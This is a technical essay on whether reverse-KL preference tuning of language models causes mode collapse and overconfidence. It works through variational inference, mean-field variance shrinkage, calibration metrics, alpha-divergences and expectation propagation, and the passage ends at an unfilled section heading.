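# Does mode-seeking training make aligned language models overconfident about uncertain values?

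## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build AI chatbots rarely release a language model straight after its first round of training, which only teaches it to continue text. They tune it further, largely on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Tuning makes the model a usable assistant, but several groups of researchers have found that it also narrows the range of answers the model gives. One explanation is that the usual tuning objectives have the same mathematical form as a family of statistical approximations that tend to underestimate uncertainty. Tuned models may therefore be overconfident, both about uncertain facts and about moral and political questions on which informed people disagree.

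Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give an invented example in which a survey asks for the best way to reduce income inequality. In the survey, 55% of respondents choose a higher minimum wage, 20% wider access to education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. A language model given the same question puts 99% of its probability on the minimum wage. Slocum and colleagues object mainly that such a model fails to represent the range of views and may entrench the dominant view as more people get their information from the model.

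Whether the model is also overconfident depends on what the 99% means. If it is a forecast of what a randomly chosen respondent will say, it is 44 percentage points too high. If it is the probability that a higher minimum wage is the best policy, it is harder to fault, because 55% support for a policy doesn't mean the policy has a 55% chance of being right. The 99% may also not represent a belief at all, just as an adviser who must name one policy can name the same one every time and still have serious doubts about it.

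### A model as a probability distribution

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software draws a token from these, appends it and repeats the process. As Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, sets out, the probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

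$$P(x) = \prod_{t} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

If "higher" has probability 0.6 after some prompt, and "wages" has probability 0.5 once the model has written "higher", then "higher wages" has probability 0.3. So each prompt has a distribution over every answer the model could produce, and the reply a user sees is one draw from it. For a multiple-choice question, anyone with access to the probabilities can read this distribution directly. Slocum and colleagues prompted models to begin with the letter of their chosen answer and compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Nobody can list every possible answer to an essay question, so researchers have to draw many samples and see how much they vary.

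Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. With four options, the maximum is ln 4, or 1.39. The survey's 55/20/15/10 split has an entropy of 1.17. The model's distribution has an entropy of 0.07 if the leftover 1% divides evenly among the other three options. For numerical quantities, statisticians more often use the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

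The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions, and its value depends on which of them comes first. Write p for a target and q for an approximation to it. The reverse KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

the average of log q minus log p over answers drawn from q. The forward KL, KL(p||q), averages log p minus log q over answers drawn from p. Both are zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise, but they penalise different mistakes.

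A two-outcome version of the survey illustrates this, with the minimum wage at 55% and everything else at 45%, while the model's distribution q gives them 99% and 1%. The reverse KL is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.55) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.45), about 0.54. The forward KL is 0.55 ln(0.55/0.99) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.01), about 1.39. As the model's 1% shrinks towards zero, the reverse KL only approaches 0.60, because answers that q rarely produces contribute little to the average. The forward KL grows without limit. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the target is 99/1 and the approximation is 55/45, the KL values swap too. The reverse KL is then 1.39, because q puts 45% of its probability where the target has only 1%.

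### What each stage of training optimises

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, divides the training of a model into pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each next token. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert shows one completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes on to describe what Jeb Bush and John McCain were doing that year. A post-trained model given the same words names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

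Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses, using the same next-token objective but computing the loss only on the response tokens. Lambert shows in *Regularization* that this amounts to minimising the forward KL from the training data to the model, because the loss and the KL differ only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change.

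Preference tuning comes next and works from comparisons. People, or increasingly other AI models, see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer the annotator picked. They then adjust the language model π to maximise

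$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Beta sets the weight of this penalty, so a smaller beta lets the model drift further. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

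Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker that marks each answer right or wrong, for example by comparing the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known solution. Training then maximizes the average mark, with or without a KL penalty.

The mix of training stages has changed over time. Lambert's *Training Overview* describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's template for early chatbots, as using about 10,000 instruction examples followed by RLHF on about 100,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 used large-scale RLVR near the start and preference reward models only in its final stage. Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and merge them by on-policy distillation, in which a final model generates answers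 and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to them. A current chatbot is therefore trained on several objectives in sequence, and examining the finished model is not enough to attribute a habit in its answers to any one of them.

### Posteriors, approximations and calibration

The suspicion about reverse KL comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible values of some unknown, and reweights each value by how well it predicts the data. The result is the posterior. Its peak is at the most probable value, and its variance measures the uncertainty that remains, which is often what the analyst most wants to know.

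Exact posteriors are usually too hard to compute. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) reviews a common alternative, which is to choose a family of simpler distributions and search it for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by KL. The standard choice is the reverse KL, because it is an average over the approximation, which is easy to sample from. If the family contains the posterior, the direction of the KL makes no difference, because both directions reach zero there. The direction can matter when the posterior has two separate peaks and the family contains only distributions with one. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a distribution wide enough to cover both peaks, because much of its probability falls in the valley between them, but it only lightly penalizes a distribution that covers one peak and ignores the other. Researchers call this tendency mode-seeking,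 a mode being a peak.

Calibration is the usual test of a language model's confidence. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three ways to measure confidence: from the probabilities of the tokens, from a statement in the answer such as "I am 80% sure", and from behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another.

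The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into bins B by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 95% confidence and gets 80 right, then another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the 95% bin and zero in the 60% bin, so the ECE is 7.5 points. The ECE changes with the choice of bins. A model could also get a perfect score of zero by attaching its overall accuracy, here 70%, to every answer, which wouldn't show which answers to distrust. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), doesn't give that strategy a perfect score.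 It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

Both measures need someone to mark each answer right or wrong. For the inequality question, that is possible only if the task is to predict the respondents' answers. Developers seldom publish calibration results even when answers are easy to mark. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

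### The argument in five premises

Parts of the argument are widely repeated. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe the link between reverse KL and mode-seeking as a common belief, then dispute that it carries over to reinforcement learning. The full argument has five premises, and if any of them is false, it fails as an explanation. Its conclusion could still be true, because tuned models might be overconfident for reasons unrelated to KL. One possible reason is that most benchmarks reward guessing, since, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

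1. Approximations that minimise reverse KL understate uncertainty. The textbook case is a bell curve that treats correlated unknowns as independent: *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) shows that reverse KL then makes the variances too small while forward KL gets them right, and *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (2017) calls the underestimate a "well-known phenomenon". For the argument to go through, something similar has to happen with approximations as flexible as a language model, which is a long way from a bell curve.

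2. Preference tuning minimises a reverse KL. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the tuned model to a target distribution, proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/beta). On their reading the reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence and the target is the posterior. The identity needs the KL penalty to be on. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, notes that many RLVR recipes leave it out, as do GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. So either enough of a model's tuning has to run with the penalty, or another stage has to supply a reverse KL of its own, as on-policy distillation does.

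3. Tuned models therefore spread their answers too narrowly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes this step for models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and attributes their loss of variety to reverse KL. "Too narrowly" needs a yardstick. If the yardstick is the target distribution, training has to stop short of the target and settle on something narrower, as the single hump does with two peaks. If it is the spread of opinion among people, a model could match its target perfectly and still be too narrow, because the target is. Slocum and colleagues argue for a fault in the target: in their analysis the KL term itself makes the best possible model overweight majority views.

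4. A narrow spread of answers is overconfidence. For that, the probability of an answer has to stand for how likely the answer is to be correct, and often there are many acceptable answers and no question of correctness. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for short stories about a doctor, it kept calling the doctor Amelia. That is a narrow spread, and it would be odd to call it certainty about anything.

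5. What holds for facts holds for contested values. A factual question has an answer key against which to call a model too sure. A contested one needs some other standard for the right amount of doubt, perhaps the division of opinion in a population, perhaps the doubt a careful and well-informed person would have, and these can differ widely. The premise also needs the uncertainty to be in the training signal to begin with, so that tuning has something to understate. Annotators certainly disagree: Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which they agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. Some of that disagreement reflects a real difference in values and some is carelessness or a near-tie between two answers, and a single recorded choice looks the same in either case.

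## Why reverse-KL approximations understate variance

The first premise is that approximations fitted by reverse KL understate uncertainty. This is a theorem in the textbook case, where the target is a Gaussian (a bell curve with one dimension per unknown) and the approximation is a Gaussian without correlations. Statisticians call an approximation that treats the unknowns as independent a mean-field approximation, and they use it largely because it takes less computation. A full Gaussian over 1,000 unknowns needs about 500,000 variances and covariances, while the mean-field version needs 1,000 variances.

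### The mean-field result

Let the target p have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each unknown, and the other entries record how strongly pairs of unknowns move together. The inverse of Σ is the precision matrix, Λ. The approximation q has mean ν, variances ψ₁ to ψₙ and no covariances. For these two Gaussians the reverse KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[(\nu-\mu)^\top \Lambda (\nu-\mu) + \sum_i \Lambda_{ii}\psi_i - \sum_i \ln \psi_i + \ln\det\Sigma - n\Bigr]$$

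Only the first term involves ν. It is never negative and equals zero when ν = μ, so the approximation gets the mean right. Each variance appears twice, in a term Λᵢᵢψᵢ that grows with the variance and a term −ln ψᵢ that falls with it. The minimum is where the derivative, Λᵢᵢ − 1/ψᵢ, equals zero:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}$$

The best approximation therefore matches the diagonal of the precision matrix, although the analyst wanted the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, gave an early statement of this solution. Westling and McCormick (2019), in *Beyond prediction*, show with a standard identity for matrix inverses that it can only err on the low side:

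$$\frac{1}{\Lambda_{kk}} = \Sigma_{kk} - \Sigma_{k,-k}\,(\Sigma_{-k,-k})^{-1}\,\Sigma_{-k,k}$$

Here −k stands for all the unknowns other than k. The subtracted term is the part of k's variance that the other unknowns account for. It is zero if k is uncorrelated with all of them and positive otherwise. The remainder is the variance k would have if the exact values of all the others were known. The approximation uses this remainder as k's variance even though those values are unknown.

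Take two unknowns, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The covariance matrix has determinant 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so both diagonal entries of the precision matrix Λ are 1/0.19. The approximation therefore gives each unknown a variance of 0.19, when the true variance is 1. Its standard deviation is 0.44, and its nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 61% of the time.

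The mean-field family includes a Gaussian with the correct variances, but a narrower one has a lower reverse KL. The target's probability is concentrated along a narrow diagonal ridge. An independent Gaussian with both variances equal to 1 is round, so much of its probability falls on either side of the ridge, where the target has almost none. Its reverse KL is 3.43. Shrinking the Gaussian until it mostly fits on the ridge lowers the reverse KL to 0.83, the minimum for this family.

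Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that the same thing happens with any number of unknowns. The approximation never overstates a variance, and it understates at least one unless the unknowns are all uncorrelated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives each unknown 19% of its true variance when there are two unknowns and 10% when there are 64. They also prove that the approximation understates entropy, but by their formulas the shortfall per unknown falls from 0.42 with two unknowns to 0.04 with 64, and it goes to zero as the number grows. Ignoring the correlations makes the approximation spread into regions that the target leaves empty, which almost makes up for the entropy lost to the smaller variances. An approximation can therefore have nearly the right entropy while its variance for every unknown is about a tenth of what it should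 be.

Real posteriors are seldom exactly Gaussian, but many come close with enough data, and *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* derives the same precision-matching rule for that large-sample setting. To test other cases, Margossian and Saul fitted mean-field Gaussians to five posteriors from applied statistics, including a disease map of Finland and a model of prostate cancer data. They compared the variances with those from long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower sampling method that doesn't assume independence. Some individual variances were too large, but on average they were too small in all five models. Margossian and Saul also note Turner and Sahani's finding that the approximation can overstate entropy when the target is a mixture of heavily overlapping bell curves.

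### A target with two peaks

Reverse KL can also understate variance when there is only one unknown, and so no correlation to ignore. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 10, of which 9 comes from the distance between the peaks and the centre. If we approximate it with a single Gaussian, one that sits on the right-hand peak has a reverse KL of 0.69, while one with the correct mean and variance has a reverse KL of 0.94. Minimising reverse KL therefore selects a fit with about a tenth of the true variance and a mean that is off by 3. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Jerfel, Wang and colleagues, 2021) plots this kind of fit next to the forward-KL fit, which covers both peaks.

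The 0.69 is ln 2, and it hardly changes if the ignored peak moves further away. In general, if an approximation exactly fits a well-separated peak with a share w of the target's probability, its reverse KL is −ln w. A peak with 55% of the probability gives 0.60, the same ceiling as in the minimum-wage example.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, show that treating the coordinates as independent can be enough to make an approximation collapse onto one peak, even when each coordinate can have any distribution, including one with two peaks. Their target is an equal mixture of two round bell curves in the plane, centred at (−m, −m) and (m, m). At m = 3, the fitted approximation settles on one of the two curves, and the starting point of the optimisation determines which.

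An approximation with independent coordinates can't split its probability between just the peaks at (−3, −3) and (3, 3). If each coordinate is near −3 half the time and near 3 half the time, a quarter of the probability falls near each of the four corners, including (−3, 3) and (3, −3), where the target has almost none. Sheng and colleagues prove that once the peaks are far enough apart along two coordinates, every optimal approximation puts nearly all its probability on one peak. A better optimiser wouldn't help, because the optimum itself has this problem.

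If a target has two peaks that don't overlap, and the approximating family can fit either one exactly but not both, the reverse-KL approximation puts all its probability on the larger peak. A target split 55/45 gets an approximation split 100/0, and a small change in the target to 45/55 moves all of the approximation's probability to the other peak. This resembles the model that put 99% on the minimum wage, but the mechanism may be different.

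### What happens when the family contains the target

All these shortfalls depend on the restriction placed on q. In the two-variable example, if the approximation can have a covariance as well as two variances, minimising reverse KL recovers the variances of 1 and the correlation of 0.9. *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference* (2025) states the general result that a Gaussian family with a full covariance matrix recovers a Gaussian target's mean and precision exactly. The restriction also matters for two-peaked targets. Sheng and colleagues rotate the axes of their example by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate runs through both peaks and the other is perpendicular to it. In these coordinates the target is a product of two independent distributions, so a family that can choose its own rotation contains the target, and the optimum covers both peaks.

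Reverse KL does not inherently favor narrow distributions, because an exact match gets the best score however broad the target p is. Premise 1 is therefore false for reverse KL in general, and plausible only if the approximating family does not contain p. Jerfel and colleagues include that condition when they state the underestimate, but people tend to omit it when they repeat the claim.

Even when the approximating family nearly contains the target, the variance can be badly wrong. In *Practical Bounds on the Error of Bayesian Posterior Approximations*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2018) compare a standard Gaussian approximation, q, with a target that has a similar hump but heavier tails. They prove that the target's variance can exceed q's by any factor while the reverse KL stays below 0.802, and their numerical calculations suggest that this bound could be lowered to 0.12. The extra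 variance comes from rare, extreme values. Reverse KL is an average over q, which almost never produces those values, so a low reverse KL is poor evidence that the variance is right.

Training may also fail to find the optimum. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) studies cases where the family contains the target. The target has a third of its probability on one bell curve and two thirds on another. The approximation is also a mixture of two bell curves, with adjustable centres and weights. Gradient descent on the reverse KL still collapsed in some runs, as one component moved onto a peak and the other's weight fell to zero. With the weights fixed at the correct values and only the centres trained, both centres could move to the same peak. A normalizing flow, a neural network that bends a simple distribution into a complicated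 one, covered both peaks when each was 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint but collapsed at 3.1.

This happens because training estimates reverse KL from samples of the approximation itself. If the approximation stops producing samples near the second peak, the estimate contains no sign of that peak. In a simplified version with fixed weights, Soletskyi and colleagues find that the collapsed solution is unstable when the peaks are close together, so training never ends there. Past a critical distance it becomes stable, and the outcome depends on where training starts. This kind of collapse is a failure of optimisation, so it could affect even a very flexible model. Whether language models collapse this way, or count as a restricted family at all, depends on how developers train them.

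### Too sure of the parameters, too unsure of the predictions

So far the unknowns have been parameters, such as the slopes in a regression. People usually care more about predictions, and the textbook account is incomplete for those. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mean-field approximation can understate the variance of every parameter and still overstate the variance of its predictions.

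To see the effect in the two-variable example, let the unknowns be slopes θ₁ and θ₂, so that the prediction for inputs x₁ and x₂ is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. With a correlation of 0.9, the slopes are likely to be high together or low together, so their sum is very uncertain but their difference is known quite precisely. For an input of length one, the true variance of the prediction is 1.9 when x₁ = x₂ and 0.1 when x₁ = −x₂. The approximation is round, so it gives a variance of 0.19 in both directions.

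| Prediction for an input of length one | True variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along x₁ = x₂ | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| Along x₁ = −x₂ | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.9 |

The approximation greatly understates the variance in one direction and overstates it in the other. The two ratios of approximate to true variance average to exactly 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that this holds for any Gaussian target when the ratios are averaged over its principal directions, the perpendicular axes of its ellipse. An approximation that understates the variance in some of these directions must therefore overstate it in others.

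Which direction matters depends on the new inputs. The posterior in the example would arise if both slopes had a prior variance of 1.9 and the two inputs had always moved in exactly opposite directions in the training data. Such data provide a lot of information about the difference between the slopes and none about their sum. If new inputs follow the same pattern, they all lie along the diagonal where the approximation overstates the variance by 90%. The tenfold understatement along the other diagonal affects only inputs unlike those in the training data.

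The main theorem of Odgers and colleagues generalises this. In a linear regression with Gaussian noise of known size and the same prior variance for every slope, the mean-field variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is never lower than the exact one. Their proof shows that the average excess is proportional to the total amount by which the approximation understates the slopes' variances. The same error therefore makes the approximation overconfident about the slopes and underconfident, on average, about predictions at the training inputs. If test inputs are equally likely to come from any direction, the predictions are overconfident on average.

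More parameters can make the problem much worse. If the prior variance stays at 1.9 and the true variance along the data stays at 0.1, but there are 1,024 inputs that all vary along a single diagonal line, the mean-field variance along that line is 1.87, almost what it would be with no data. Odgers and colleagues prove that it converges to the prior variance as the number of inputs grows. They also trained two small Bayesian neural networks, which have a distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each, on the same wavy curve. The network with 512 units per layer had much wider uncertainty bands around the data than the one with 16. This is only one example on toy data, and the theorem covers only linear models.

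These results don't transfer directly to preference tuning, where the approximation is itself a distribution over answers, with no further step from parameters to predictions. But they show that we can't infer overconfidence about a particular question from overall narrowness. An approximation that reverse KL makes too narrow overall can still overstate the uncertainty about one question, and that may well be the kind of question people ask most.

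### Cold posteriors

Odgers and colleagues connect their theorem to a puzzle in Bayesian deep learning. A cold posterior is a posterior raised to the power 1/T, with the temperature T below 1, and rescaled so that its total probability is one. This makes the distribution narrower, and so more certain, than Bayes' rule justifies. Yet *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) reported that an image classifier made better predictions on new images at temperatures far below 1. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures also went with higher scores in a Bayesian form of reinforcement learning on simple video games.

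If mean-field predictions are too uncertain on familiar inputs, lowering the temperature T below 1 should improve them. For a Gaussian, temperature multiplies every variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. In the two-slope example, a temperature of 0.53 reduces the variance from 0.19 to the correct 0.1 for inputs that resemble the training data. For inputs along the other diagonal, the correct temperature is 10. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in regressions with 500 parameters on standard data sets. Temperatures below 1 brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones on the training data and on similar test data. For test data from outside the training range, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1.

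This can't fully explain cold posteriors, because the 2020 experiments used MCMC sampling, which makes no mean-field assumption. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors assume far more label noise than carefully labelled image collections contain, and that cooling compensates. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes most of the effect to data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) and finds that networks can do about as well without cooling. The benefit of a cold posterior is therefore weak evidence about reverse KL either way, since a wrong prior or augmented data could produce it even if the approximation were exact.

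## What alpha-divergences and expectation propagation add

If reverse KL makes a restricted approximation too narrow, an obvious remedy is to minimise a different divergence. Reverse and forward KL both belong to the alpha-divergence family, and the expectation propagation algorithm approximately minimises forward KL. Comparing the approximations these methods produce on problems with a known answer shows how much of the lost variance comes from reverse KL and how much from the restriction.

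### A family that contains both KLs

For any number α other than 0 and 1, the alpha-divergence between a target p and an approximation q is

$$D_\alpha(p\|q) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1 - \int p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx\right)$$

Like the KLs, the alpha-divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. At α = 0 the formula gives zero divided by zero, but its limit is reverse KL, KL(q||p). The product inside the integral equals q(x)(p(x)/q(x))^α, which for small α is close to q(x)(1 + α ln(p(x)/q(x))). The integral is then about 1 − α KL(q||p), and the α cancels. Replacing α with 1 − α swaps p and q, so the limit at α = 1 is forward KL. In the minimum-wage example, with a 55/45 target and a 99/1 model, the divergence is 0.54 at α = 0, 0.78 at α = 0.5 and 1.39 at α = 1.

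This is the convention in Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005), but other papers number the family differently. Shun-ichi Amari's original version puts reverse KL at −1 and forward KL at 1. Minka's *Power EP* (2004) and *Stochastic Expectation Propagation* (2015) both use that version. Amari's α equals 2α − 1 in the numbering used here, so "α = 0" can mean reverse KL in one paper and the halfway point between reverse and forward KL in another. Several papers on language models reverse the direction and put reverse KL at 1.

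Minka illustrates the effect of α with a small example. A variable x is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, and a second variable y always equals x. The approximation has to treat x and y as independent. For every α up to 0.5, the best approximation puts all its probability on x = y = 1, whatever the probability of the less likely value. Above 0.5, it also gives the less likely value some probability, which is 16% at α = 0.75 and the correct 25% at α = 1. At α = 1, x and y each have the right probabilities, but because the approximation treats them as independent, it puts 37.5% of the probability on cases where they differ, which have zero probability under the target.

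### Expectation propagation

Forward KL is hard to minimise because it is an average over the target. If q is a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, the best q has the same mean and covariance as the target. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) states this rule, called moment matching, in its general form for exponential-family distributions. The rule is little help by itself, because the target's mean and covariance are what the analyst is trying to find.

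Expectation propagation (EP) gets round this by handling the target in pieces. A posterior is a product of factors, typically the prior and one term for each observation. EP gives each exact factor a simple stand-in, usually shaped like a Gaussian, so that the product of the stand-ins is a Gaussian too. This product is the approximation q. The algorithm then goes round the factors, repeating four steps:

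1. Divide q by the stand-in for one factor. What remains is the cavity distribution.
2. Multiply the cavity distribution by the exact factor. The result is the tilted distribution.
3. Find the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the tilted distribution, and make it the new q.
4. Divide the new q by the cavity distribution. This gives the new stand-in for the factor, which goes back into the product.

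Suppose the cavity distribution for a single unknown has mean 0 and variance 1, and the exact factor rules out negative values. The tilted distribution is then the right half of a bell curve, with mean 0.80 and variance 0.36. The new q is the Gaussian with that mean and variance, and the new stand-in is a Gaussian with mean 1.25 and variance 0.57. Reverse KL can't be used with this factor because it is infinite for every Gaussian, since every Gaussian has some probability below zero, where the tilted distribution has none.

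Step 3 minimises a forward KL exactly, but from the tilted distribution, which contains one exact factor and approximations of the others. Minimising the forward KL from the full posterior is usually intractable, and Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien (2011), in *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation*, describe the procedure as an approximate way of doing it. *Adversarial α-divergence Minimization for Bayesian Approximate Inference* (2019) notes more generally that minimising an alpha-divergence from the full posterior is intractable except as α goes to 0. Minka shows that α = 0 is also the only value at which minimising the divergence factor by factor has the same solutions as minimising it from the full posterior.

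EP can nevertheless recover variance that reverse KL loses. In *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems*, Hjort and Titterington (2026, written in 2010) study data from a mixture of sources, where the source of each observation is unknown. Suppose a medical test is right 80% of the time, half the population has the condition, and we estimate that share from 100 test results. The correct standard deviation is about 8.3 percentage points. The usual reverse-KL method, variational Bayes, treats the share and each person's true status as independent and gives 5 points, which would be correct if we knew everyone's true status. Hjort and Titterington prove that moment matching gets the variance right as the data accumulate.

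Their proof requires an approximating family with enough parameters. With four known sources instead of two, the mixing shares have three free means and six free variances and covariances, but the standard family, the Dirichlet distribution, has only four parameters. In earlier simulations that Hjort and Titterington cite, the EP-style approximation for four sources was better than a simpler method's but still somewhat too narrow.

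### Power EP and black-box alpha

Power EP removes and reinserts only a fraction of a factor at a time, by raising it to a power. Minka proposed it mainly for convenience, since a factor such as 1/(x² + 1) leads to awkward integrals but becomes a simple polynomial when raised to the power −1. In the numbering used here, using the power α amounts to minimising the alpha-divergence from each tilted distribution. A power of 1 gives ordinary EP, and the method approaches variational Bayes as the power goes to zero.

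*Black-Box α-Divergence Minimization* (Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues, 2016) adapted power EP for large models. Power EP stores a separate stand-in for every observation, which takes too much memory with a large data set. Black-box alpha uses one stand-in for all observations. This gives a single objective that ordinary gradient descent can minimise, using random draws from q to estimate the averages.

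Sharing the stand-in can make the approximation less accurate. In one of their worked examples, the exact posterior is a Gaussian with no correlations, so the mean-field family contains it. Each of the two observations is informative about only one of the two slopes. The true variance of each slope is 0.5, and power EP recovers it. By their formula, black-box alpha gives 0.58 at α = 1, because it averages over two observations that ought to have different stand-ins. It recovers the true posterior only as α goes to zero.

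### Three measures of uncertainty

*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, by Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, proves that if the target has correlations, an approximation without them can match at most one of three measures of its uncertainty. The first is the marginal variances, which describe each unknown by itself. The second is the marginal precisions, which are the diagonal entries of the precision matrix and are what reverse KL matches in the Gaussian case. The third is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which for a Gaussian fixes the joint entropy of the unknowns. The result holds for non-Gaussian distributions too, and for any choice of divergence or other method of choosing the approximation.

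The earlier example of two unknowns, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, shows why. An approximation without correlations can adjust only its two variances, which are equal by symmetry. Both must be 1 to match the marginal variances, or 0.19 to match the precisions. To match the entropy, their product must equal the determinant of the true covariance matrix, 0.19, so each must be about 0.44.

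A second theorem concerns which of these answers each divergence selects. If the target is a Gaussian and the approximation is a Gaussian without correlations, the estimated variances rise steadily as α goes from 0 to 1. They start at the precision-matching values under reverse KL and end at the correct variances under forward KL. The paper calls the divergences in between Rényi divergences. Solving its equations for the 0.9 example gives these values:

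| α | Variance of each unknown (true value 1) | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Error in joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reverse KL) | 0.19 | 61% | −0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 68% | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 91% | +0.54 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 1 | 95% | +0.83 |

Forward KL gives the right interval for each unknown, but it overestimates the joint entropy by as much as reverse KL underestimates it. It gives the difference between the two unknowns a variance of 2, ten times the true value of 0.2. In this example, α = 0.5 gives the right joint entropy, but the intervals are still too short. Some value of α between 0 and 1 always matches the entropy of a Gaussian target, but Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul find that this value changes with the number of unknowns and the strength of the correlations. An analyst would have to know the target's covariance to choose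 the right α.

They also tested five non-Gaussian targets. The entropies followed the predicted order on all five, but the variances didn't on three, including a small model of the effect of test coaching in eight schools. So for realistic posteriors, moving towards forward KL seems to widen the approximation as a whole but doesn't reliably widen the estimate for each unknown.

The theorem applies to alpha-divergences from the whole target. EP approximates the target factor by factor, and the number of factors can change its answer a great deal. Minka shows that running EP on n identical copies of a factor gives the same result as running power EP on their product with α = 1/n. Suppose the 0.9 posterior comes from a prior without correlations and data about the difference between the two unknowns. If we treat all the data as one factor, EP gives the correct variances of 1. Splitting the data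 into two equal factors gives 0.44, and splitting it into ten gives 0.21, hardly better than reverse KL. An algorithm that minimises forward KL at every step can therefore produce almost as much overconfidence as one that minimises reverse KL.

### What the alternatives cost

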